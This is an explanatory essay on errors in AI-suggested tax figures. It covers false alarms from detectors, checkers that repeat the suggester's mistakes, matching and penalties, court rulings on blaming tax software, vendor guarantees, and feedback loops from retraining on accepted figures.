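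### How many prompts are justified

Suppose taxpayers are about to file 1,000,000 returns, 5% of which contain an error. A detector flags 60% of the returns with errors and 4% of the correct ones. Each flagged return triggers one prompt.

| | Wrong returns | Correct returns | All returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 30,000 | 38,000 | 68,000 |
| Not flagged | 20,000 | 912,000 | 932,000 |

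Of the 68,000 prompts, 30,000 (44%) are justified. The other 38,000 appear on correct returns. The detector flags only 4% of correct returns, but there are 19 correct returns for every wrong one, so the false alarms outnumber the justified prompts.

With e for the share of returns that are wrong, s for the share of wrong returns that the detector flags, and f for the share of correct returns that it flags, the justified share is

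justified share = es / [es + (1 − e)f]

If only 1% of returns are wrong, the same detector produces 6,000 justified prompts and 39,600 false alarms, so the share of prompts that are justified falls to 13%. A company that improves its suggestions therefore makes its prompts less reliable unless it also makes the detector more selective. At the original error rate, a detector that flagged 40% of wrong returns and 1% of correct ones would raise the justified share to 68%, but it would miss 30,000 wrong returns instead of 20,000.

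Whether the prompts reduce errors overall depends on how users respond. If users corrected a quarter of the wrong returns that were flagged, roughly as participants in the Exeter experiment did for individual expenses, they would remove 7,500 errors. If they also spoiled 12.3% of the correct returns that were flagged, as happened with the fuel for Michael's car, they would add about 4,700, so the prompts would still do more good than harm. But if only 1% of returns were wrong to begin with, users would correct 1,500 and spoil about 4,900, and the number of wrong returns would rise by about a third.

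The 12.3% figure is pessimistic because it comes from the expense that users most visibly spoiled. But at a 1% error rate, the prompts would do net harm if users spoiled more than 3.8% of the correct returns the detector flagged. A tax authority can't tell whether it is above that threshold by counting adjustments, because the count would include both corrections and new errors.

False alarms may also lead people to ignore later prompts that are justified. Someone who has checked three correct entries in three years because of prompts may ignore the fourth prompt, even if it is the first to flag a real error. Neither the Australian trial nor the British experiment followed people over several returns to see if this happens.

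One way to reduce false alarms is to use two models. Goldman and colleagues describe a version that alerts the user if an entry fails either of two models' tests, and another that does so only if it fails both. Suppose each model alone flags 60% of wrong returns and 4% of correct ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| When the software shows a prompt | Wrong returns flagged | Correct returns flagged | Prompts that are justified |
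|---|---|---|---|
| One model flags the return | 30,000 | 38,000 | 44% |
| Either of two models flags it | 42,000 | 74,480 | 36% |
| Both models flag it | 18,000 | 1,520 | 92% |

A designer could use the stricter rule for small amounts and the looser one where a missed error would be expensive. But the last two rows hold only if the models make unrelated mistakes. If both always flag the same returns, the second model adds nothing and every row is identical to the first.

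### When the checker makes the same mistake

Two models are especially likely to make the same mistake when one suggests a figure and the other checks it. Suppose Karin, a piano tuner who cycles to her customers, accepts the software's suggestion of €600 for car costs, which is an average from three similar tuners. A checker that uses the same three tuners will also predict €600, so it will find no discrepancy and let the false claim through without a prompt. If Karin correctly enters €0 instead, the checker may well flag it.

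Suppose half of the 50,000 wrong returns in the example are wrong because the taxpayer accepted a bad suggestion, and the checker misses all of these because it makes the same mistakes that produced the suggestions. It still flags 60% of the other 25,000, or 15,000 returns, and still raises 38,000 false alarms. It therefore finds 30% of all wrong returns instead of 60%, and only 28% of its prompts are justified.

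Replacing the nearest-neighbour method with a neural network would not solve this if the network were trained on the same returns. If piano tuners commonly overstate their car costs, both methods learn the inflated amount as normal. The two models may still make some different mistakes, so a second algorithm has some value, but mainly for errors caused by the method rather than the data.

A check is independent to the extent that it uses evidence that would still be right if the suggestion were wrong. For Karin's return, that might mean the following:

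| Wrong figure | Check that would repeat the mistake | More independent check |
|---|---|---|
| €34 read from an €84 receipt | Comparing it with text from the same OCR run | Comparing it with the card payment in her bank account |
| €600 for car costs | Comparing it with the same piano tuners | Asking whether she uses a car for work |
| €140 ukulele filed as equipment | Comparing it with her other purchases from music shops | Asking whom she bought it for |
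| 14-kilometre commute carried forward | Comparing it with last year's return | Calculating the distance from her current address |

Tax authorities already have some evidence of this kind. California's tax authority compares the withholding that a taxpayer enters with what her employer reported to the state's employment department, and automatically revises the return if the two differ. The ATO's matched data can serve the same purpose. The Intuit patent allows a model to use sources outside the return, but it also describes models built from earlier years' returns. Those returns are independent evidence only to the extent that the people who filed them didn't rely on the same suggestions.

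A source can independently check a figure only if the figure didn't come from that source. If Karin types her wages from her payslips, the employer's report is separate evidence. If the software pre-filled the wages from that report, comparing the two only confirms that it copied the number correctly. If the dental practice counted a bonus twice, the error will be in both. The software therefore has to record where each figure came from and choose the check accordingly.

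Retraining can weaken a check that was fairly independent at first. The ATO retrains its models regularly to improve their accuracy, which is sensible when prices and working habits change. But if thousands of piano tuners accept a suggested €600, those claims will enter next year's data, and the model will treat other amounts as more unusual. Prompts could have a similar effect if people lowered genuine claims to avoid them. Developers could limit this by training on audited returns, or at least by leaving out figures that people accepted unchanged.

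Testers can also directly measure how independent the checker is of the suggestion software. They would plant two sets of errors in simulated returns, one typed by people and one produced by the software, with similar amounts of tax at stake. If the checker flags 60% of the typed errors and 5% of the suggested ones, its overall detection rate poorly predicts how it will perform as more of the return comes from software.

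## Finding and correcting errors after filing

After a taxpayer submits a return containing a wrong figure they accepted, the tax authority can compare the return with what employers, banks and others have reported about them. Tax officials call this matching, and it finds an error only if somebody else has reported the right figure.

### What matching can find

| What Karin filed | What others reported | Result of matching |
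|---|---|---|
| Wages of €33,000, misread from a statement showing €38,000 | €38,000 | Finds the missing €5,000 |
| Wages of €39,000, pre-filled from a report that counted a €1,000 bonus twice | €39,000 | Finds nothing, although she pays too much |
| €840 of equipment, misread from an €84 receipt | Nothing | Finds nothing |
| A €140 ukulele for her niece, categorised as equipment | Nothing | Finds nothing |

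In the second row, if Karin corrected the €39,000 to the true €38,000, her return would no longer match the employer's report, and the authority's computer would flag her for leaving out €1,000.

More reporting would expose some of the other errors. If the shop sent the authority an electronic invoice for €84, matching could catch the incorrect €840 amount, but it could not identify the ukulele as an error because the invoice would show what Karin bought but not whom it was for.

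The IRS does its matching through the Automated Underreporter Program. According to *Compliance presence*, a page of the IRS's annual Data Book, the program closed 987,460 cases in fiscal year 2025 and led to $5.9 billion in additional assessments, or about $6,000 per case. The IRS also closed 497,621 audits and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax. Some of these audits were of businesses, but even if all had been of individuals, they would have covered only about one in 290 of the roughly 146 million individual returns. An American who categorised ukuleles as equipment, as Karin did, could therefore do so for many years before an official asked about it.

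### From a mismatch to a bill

An American whose return doesn't match IRS records receives a CP2000 notice, which lists the changes the IRS proposes and the information behind them. The changes may raise the tax, lower it or leave it the same. The IRS's *Here's what taxpayers should know if they get a notice* explains that the CP2000 is neither a bill nor a formal audit, and that the taxpayer usually has 30 days to respond.

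The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers deal with the IRS, explains how to respond to a change the IRS proposes. If the taxpayer agrees, she signs a form and the IRS makes the adjustment, so she doesn't need to amend her return. If she disagrees, she sends an explanation and copies of her documents. If a third party's report to the IRS is wrong, she may also need to ask that party to correct it.

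The notice also contains figures that a computer has prepared for her approval. If the employer's report is wrong and she signs without checking, she accepts the same error she would have accepted in a pre-filled return. Unlike the pre-filled return, the notice is a message from the tax authority with a deadline.

A taxpayer who discovers the mistake herself can file an amended return. This is often the only remedy for errors that cost her money. If the software read an €84 receipt as €34, nobody else knows about the missing €50, so she will never receive a notice about it.

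### When officials ask for the receipts

Officials have to ask for evidence to check an expense that no third party has reported. Watson (2026), the ATO's chief data officer, said in his September *Speech to The AI Summit Australia* that a case officer often receives a "digital shoebox", a mixture of scanned receipts, bank statements, emails and photographs, some of them duplicates or irrelevant.

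The ATO has been developing AI that reads and sorts such files. It separates invoices from receipts, groups related records and highlights anomalies. Watson said that a human still applies the law and decides the outcome.

This kind of review could catch errors that matching can't. If Karin's bank record shows only the name of a music shop but her receipt lists "ukulele, child's size", a case officer has good reason to ask about the purchase. The receipt would also show that the €840 is wrong, unless the ATO's software misread the smudged print the same way.

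The case officer could also rely too heavily on the software. If it files the ukulele receipt under ordinary equipment and highlights three other documents, an officer with little time will probably look at those three. Watson gave no figures for how often the software misfiles a document or how often officers notice. As with taxpayers, an officer's final decision does not show that she checked what the software gave her.

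### The penalty on one wrong deduction

Americans whose returns understate their tax have to pay the missing tax with interest, and sometimes a penalty. The accuracy-related penalty is 20% of the underpayment if the understatement is "substantial", meaning it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. A judge applied this rule to a couple named Busch in an opinion that appears in Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* (2022).

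Suppose a taxpayer photographs her lender's statement, and the software reads $13,000 of mortgage interest as $43,000. She accepts the figure, so her deductions are $30,000 too high. If she pays 24% on each additional dollar of income, then

underpaid tax = 0.24 × $30,000 = $7,200

Suppose her correct tax was $30,000. Ten percent of that is $3,000, so the $5,000 threshold is the one that counts, and she is above it:

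penalty = 0.20 × $7,200 = $1,440

If she pays a year late and the interest rate is 7% (an invented figure), interest adds about $504, for a total of $9,144. She would have owed $7,200 of this anyway, so the mistake cost her $1,944.

If her correct tax had been $80,000, the threshold would have been $8,000 and the same underpayment would not have counted as substantial. In the original example, the software would have to overstate the deduction by more than $20,833 for the underpayment to exceed the threshold. Most errors from misread receipts are far smaller. But the IRS can also penalise negligence. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense"* (2010) describes *Lam*, a Tax Court case in which negligence was the ground for the penalty.

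The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer shows that she had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith.

### Blaming the software in court

Taxpayers often try to meet this test by showing that they relied on a competent tax professional. The Tax Court has repeatedly refused to treat reliance on tax software the same way, according to JD Supra's *The Case Against Do-It-Yourself Tax*. The court usually quotes a 2000 decision, *Bunney v. Commissioner*: "Tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into it."

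In *Lam*, the court found that no flaw in TurboTax had caused the underpayment. In *Morales v. Comm'r*, a couple blamed TurboTax for a homebuyer credit they had wrongly claimed, and the U.S. Tax Court restated its rule that misusing the software, even by accident, is not a defence.

A taxpayer named Bulakites tried the same argument in a 2017 case. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* reports that he had deducted an earlier business loss but could not produce the return for the year it arose. Accounting Today's *Tax Court says taxpayers can't blame DIY programs* adds that he lacked sufficient evidence for loan repayments and other expenses. His problem was missing records, which no tax program could have supplied.

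The Busch case is closer to the problem of unchecked figures. Candice Busch typed $21,201.25 of mortgage interest into a program that, according to the couple, accepted only whole dollars. The program dropped the decimal point and showed a deduction of $2,120,125, which reduced the couple's taxable income to zero. The IRS probably found the error through automatic matching, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen*.

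The judge upheld the penalty. The couple called the error an honest mistake, and he agreed that honest mistakes happen, but in his view their mistake was failing to review the return. The deduction stuck out "like a sore thumb" because it was at least two digits longer than any other number on the page, and even a quick glance would probably have revealed it.

By contrast, the U.S. Tax Court excused a taxpayer from a penalty for a data-entry mistake in *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011). Kurt Olsen's wife had received interest from her mother's estate, reported on a form the couple had never seen. Olsen, a patent attorney, bought a more advanced version of his tax software to handle it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake copying the rest, so the interest did not appear on the return. He reviewed the return and ran the software's checks without finding the error.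 The IRS demanded $9,297 in tax and a $1,859 penalty, but only the penalty was still in dispute at trial.

Both errors arose during data entry, and neither taxpayer noticed. Olsen had tried to get the return right and had checked it, while the Busches admitted that they had not reviewed theirs carefully, if at all. The size of the error also mattered, since a missing amount is harder to spot than two million dollars of mortgage interest. The court found that Olsen's error was isolated. Neither opinion is a precedent for later cases.

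In *Olsen*, the court excused one copying error by a man who had tried to prevent it, but did not accept that he could rely on the software. Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, nevertheless calls Olsen the first taxpayer to win with the "TurboTax defense" and criticises the court for approving it. *The TurboTax Defense*, an article in the Florida Tax Review, argues that the courts have missed a chance to clarify when relying on software is justified, and that the Treasury should issue detailed rules.

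Such rules would be useful for suggested values, because *Bunney* assumes that the taxpayer supplies the information, whereas software that reads a receipt supplies it itself. A judge could still follow the reasoning in *Busch*, since the duty to review a return doesn't depend on who entered the figures. *Olsen* would then help a taxpayer who compared the figures with her documents and missed one wrong digit. It would help her much less if she accepted €600 of car costs without owning a car, because she could have spotted that error with a moment's thought.

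AI agents may make the distinction between software and advisers harder to defend. A program that interviews a taxpayer, interprets the rules and recommends a deduction does much of what a professional does. However, a taxpayer who relies on a professional has to show that the professional was competent, and it is not obvious how she would show the same for a program.

Anita Challen, assistant commissioner at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), said that taxpayers remain accountable for the accuracy of what they or their agents provide, even "if AI tools were used in its preparation" (Dynamic Business, *ATO reveals 2026 tax time focus areas*, 2026). She also told people who had claimed too much in earlier years to amend those returns.

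### What the vendors guarantee

Tax software companies promise to pay for some errors, but these promises rarely cover figures the software has read or inferred. Intuit reimburses penalties and interest caused solely by a calculation error, but the user has to pay the missing tax (Intuit, 2026). These terms apply to TurboTax Online for tax year 2025 and to tax preparation Intuit offers through Credit Karma.

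The terms list several exclusions, including:

- the user's failure to enter all required information accurately
- misclassification of information on the return
- failure to file an amended return after Intuit has announced a correction in time

Intuit says separately that "accuracy is not guaranteed" for data its software extracts from photographs. It makes users responsible for verifying both extracted and imported data. Users are also "solely responsible" for anything that results from their use of its AI assistants.

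A misread figure is therefore almost certainly outside the guarantee, because the software calculates correctly from a wrong input. A wrong category is also outside it, and the exclusion for misclassification doesn't specify who did the classifying. In the mortgage example, Intuit would pay the $1,440 penalty and the $504 of interest if its engine had miscalculated the tax, but the taxpayer would pay both if the software had misread the statement.

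Under its maximum refund guarantee, Intuit reimburses the price of the software if a user gets a larger refund by another method, but only if both tax returns use identical data. The guarantee would not apply if the larger refund came from correcting a receipt, because the data would then differ.

FreeTaxUSA's *Accuracy Guarantee* similarly covers penalties and interest caused by errors in the company's formulas or calculations, but not those caused by inaccurate information from the user. TurboTax's *How do I submit a claim* requires users claiming under Intuit's guarantee to have double-checked their entries and to believe that they entered them correctly. That condition makes sense for typed entries, but it doesn't specify how claims are handled when the software made the entry.

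These limits contrast with TurboTax's advertising. *What is Intuit Assist?* promises users "less work and complete confidence" and describes AI that checks their returns for accuracy as they go.

A guarantee that covered misread figures up to a limit, provided the user had uploaded a legible document, would give both Intuit and the user a reason to prevent errors. The user has the document in front of her, and she would have less reason to look at it if Intuit covered every misreading. Intuit is in a much better position to know which forms its software misreads, and only Intuit can improve the software. The present terms also discourage useful complaints, because a taxpayer who learns from an IRS notice that the software misread her wages has little reason to tell Intuit if she can't claim anything.

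### Correcting the record behind the return

Amending a return doesn't correct the record that caused the error. Suppose Karin's bank has recorded her niece's savings account under Karin's tax number, and Karin removes the interest from her return. The tax agency may flag her correct return this year because it doesn't match the bank's record, and the same account will appear in her pre-filled return again next spring.

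India has a system for sending such corrections to the source. Its Annual Information Statement shows taxpayers the financial data that others have reported about them. India's Central Board of Direct Taxes (CBDT, 2024) explains that taxpayers can comment on the accuracy of every transaction. If a taxpayer reports an error, the system automatically asks the organisation that supplied the record to confirm it. The organisation can accept the comment in full or in part, or reject it. If it accepts any of the comment, it has to file a correction statement, according to Rediff's *Income Tax AIS*.

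In May 2024 the board added a display that lets taxpayers track their comments. It shows whether and when the system passed a comment to the source, when the source replied and what the reply was, according to Taxmann's *CBDT Introduces Real-time Status Display for Taxpayers in AIS* (2024).

The process connects the taxpayer's correction with the record, which an amended return does not, but it has limits. The 2024 announcement says that confirmation works for organisations that withhold or collect tax and for reporting entities, but doesn't say what happens with other records. The source also decides whether its own record was wrong. If it rejects the comment, the taxpayer still needs someone else to examine her evidence. The board's announcement doesn't say how many comments lead to a correction, so it is hard to judge how well the system works.

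Errors in suggested values come from the software's own data. If Karin removes her private phone bill from the tax return, she also has to recategorise the earlier payments in her books, or a system that copies categories from past payments will repeat the mistake. Her software could offer to recategorise the rest as soon as she corrects one.

### Learning from uncorrected errors

Uncorrected errors can also spread to other taxpayers if a company or tax authority retrains its model on filed returns. Watson told his audience that even the most sophisticated model cannot compensate for inaccurate data. Some figures in a filed return may only be what the software suggested the year before, rather than a record of what the taxpayer spent.

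Suppose a program suggests a figure for piano tuners' car costs equal to the average they claimed the year before. Half of them actually spend €200 and half spend €600, and the program starts by suggesting the true average of €400. Suppose also that people raise a figure that is too low, because a larger deduction saves them tax, but don't correct one that is too high.

| Year | Suggested | Filed by those who spent €200 | Filed by those who spent €600 | Average filed |
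|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €400 | €400 | €600 | €500 |
| 2 | €500 | €500 | €600 | €550 |
| 3 | €550 | €550 | €600 | €575 |
| 4 | €575 | €575 | €600 | €588 |

Each year's average becomes the next year's suggestion, so

next suggestion = (current suggestion + €600) / 2

The suggested value rises towards €600, although nobody's real costs have changed. The people who spent €200 claim €400 at first and almost €600 by the end.

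Real taxpayers are less one-sided than this. If half of the people who spent €200 corrected the figure, the suggestion would settle at about €467. If both groups were equally likely to accept the suggestion, it would stay at €400 because the errors in each direction would cancel out.

A mistake in the starting figure can also shrink over time, but only if enough people correct it. Suppose the program's first suggestion is €600, which is €200 too high, and everyone who changes the figure enters their true costs. If half of each group accept the suggestion, the error falls to €12.50 in four years. If 97% accept it, the error is still about €147 after ten years.

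Categories can behave differently because a model may suggest whichever is most common. Suppose software wrongly categorises 1,000 private phone bills as business costs, and users correct 300 of them. "Business" is still the more common category in the filed returns, so the retrained model makes the same suggestion again. If its developers test it against the filed categories, they will measure 70% accuracy, although every suggestion is wrong. If users had corrected 600, the model would have learned the right category.

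To prevent this, developers have to store accepted figures separately from verified ones:

| Status of a figure | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An auditor has compared an expense with its receipt | The figure is very probably right |
| Changed by the user | Karin replaces 14 kilometres with 6 | The suggestion was probably wrong, but the new figure may be wrong too |
| Accepted unchanged | Karin leaves €600 for car costs | Very little, unless there is evidence that she checked it |

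The software should keep this status when it carries a figure forward, so that an estimate Karin accepted doesn't enter the training data as though she had looked it up.

Training only on verified figures creates a different problem, because those figures are not typical. Officials choose many returns for audit because something looks wrong, and third parties verify wages far more often than tuning tools. A model trained only on audited returns might treat most expenses as false. Officials can correct for this by verifying a small random sample of ordinary returns, as the Danish researchers did when they measured evasion. Even a few thousand such returns could show whether a suggestion was drifting from what people really spend.

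### One fault in many returns

A faulty software update can put the same mistake in thousands of returns, while a person who misreads a receipt makes only one. Suppose a bank redesigns its interest statement and prints last year's total beside this year's. A tax program reads the wrong total for two weeks before anyone notices. In that time, the program's users file 400,000 returns, of which 10,000 include this bank's statement. Users correct the wrong figure in 6,000 of those returns before filing and leave it in the other 4,000.

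If the company knows only when the fault began and ended, it has to warn all 400,000 users. If it has recorded which documents each return used, it can reduce the list to 10,000. It can identify the 4,000 only if it has also kept both the suggested and the filed figures. For each suggested value, its log would therefore need to contain:

- the original document, or a reference to it
- the version of the model and of any rules that produced the figure
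- the suggested value and its confidence score
- what the user saw, and whether she changed the figure
- the filed value and any later correction

With this log, the company can repair the software, rerun it on the stored statements and recalculate the tax. It should check a sample of the results by hand before contacting users, since the repaired version may contain a new fault. It can then show each of the 4,000 users the old figure, the new one and the relevant part of the statement, and prepare an amended return for them to approve. Users could approve the new figure without checking it, but they now have a specific reason to check.

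The company should also contact users who paid too much. The bank reports interest to the tax authority, which would eventually find many of the errors in this example by matching those reports to tax returns. If the program had misread receipts instead, the log might be the only way to find the errors.

Intuit's published terms describe only what the user must do in such a correction. If Intuit announces an update and asks her to amend her return, she must do so to stay covered by the guarantee. The guarantee lasts seven years, but Intuit generally doesn't promise access to a filed return after 31 December of the filing season. A user who may want to prove an error later should therefore download her return and keep the original documents.

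A tax authority could find honest returns with the same software fault by looking for connections and patterns among them, particularly if each return recorded which program and version had produced it. Watson described how the ATO detects organised fraud by starting with a confirmed case and searching for taxpayers connected to it. The ATO has also identified unregistered tax preparers from patterns shared by many returns, such as similar deductions. Similarly, if four thousand people all reported last year's interest from the same bank, the error would be much easier to recognise across the group than in one return at a time.

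The authority could then adjust all 4,000 returns together instead of sending each taxpayer a separate notice to work out. Penalties would be harder to settle together in the United States, where the test for reasonable cause depends on each taxpayer's circumstances. Two people whose statements were misread in the same way could get different results because only one had reviewed her return. The company's log could help the taxpayer who did, because it might show that she opened the statement and corrected two figures before missing a third.
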